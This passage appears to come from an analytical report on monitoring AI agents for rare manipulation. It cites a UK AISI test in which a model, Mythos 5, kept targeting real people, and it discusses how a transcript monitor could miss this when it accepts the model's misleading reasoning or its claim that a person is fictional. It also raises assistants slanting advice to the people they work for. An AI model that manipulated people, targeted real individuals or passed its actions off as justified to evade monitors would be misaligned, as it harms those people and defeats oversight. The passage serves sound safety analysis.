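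Low rates in ordinary use are strong evidence that current models don't constantly manipulate people, but they are less reassuring about rare cases. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), people increasingly let models carry out long tasks without supervision. If an agent tried to manipulate someone in one of every 100,000 tasks, a hypothetical rate, a company that ran a million tasks a week would have about ten attempts a week. A developer would therefore need good monitoring even for a model that almost always behaves well.

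The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Anthropic said its internal systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour in UK AISI's test. But Anthropic had concluded that, in one of its own earlier incidents, a monitor reviewing transcripts afterwards would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions seem justified. A monitor could likewise miss a model targeting a real person if it accepts the model's claim that the person is fictional.

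Anthropic's scan also started by looking for signs of internet access, and an assistant advising its own manager may leave none. The scan is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic's agents seldom attack strangers online, but almost no evidence about how often assistants slant their advice to the people they work for.
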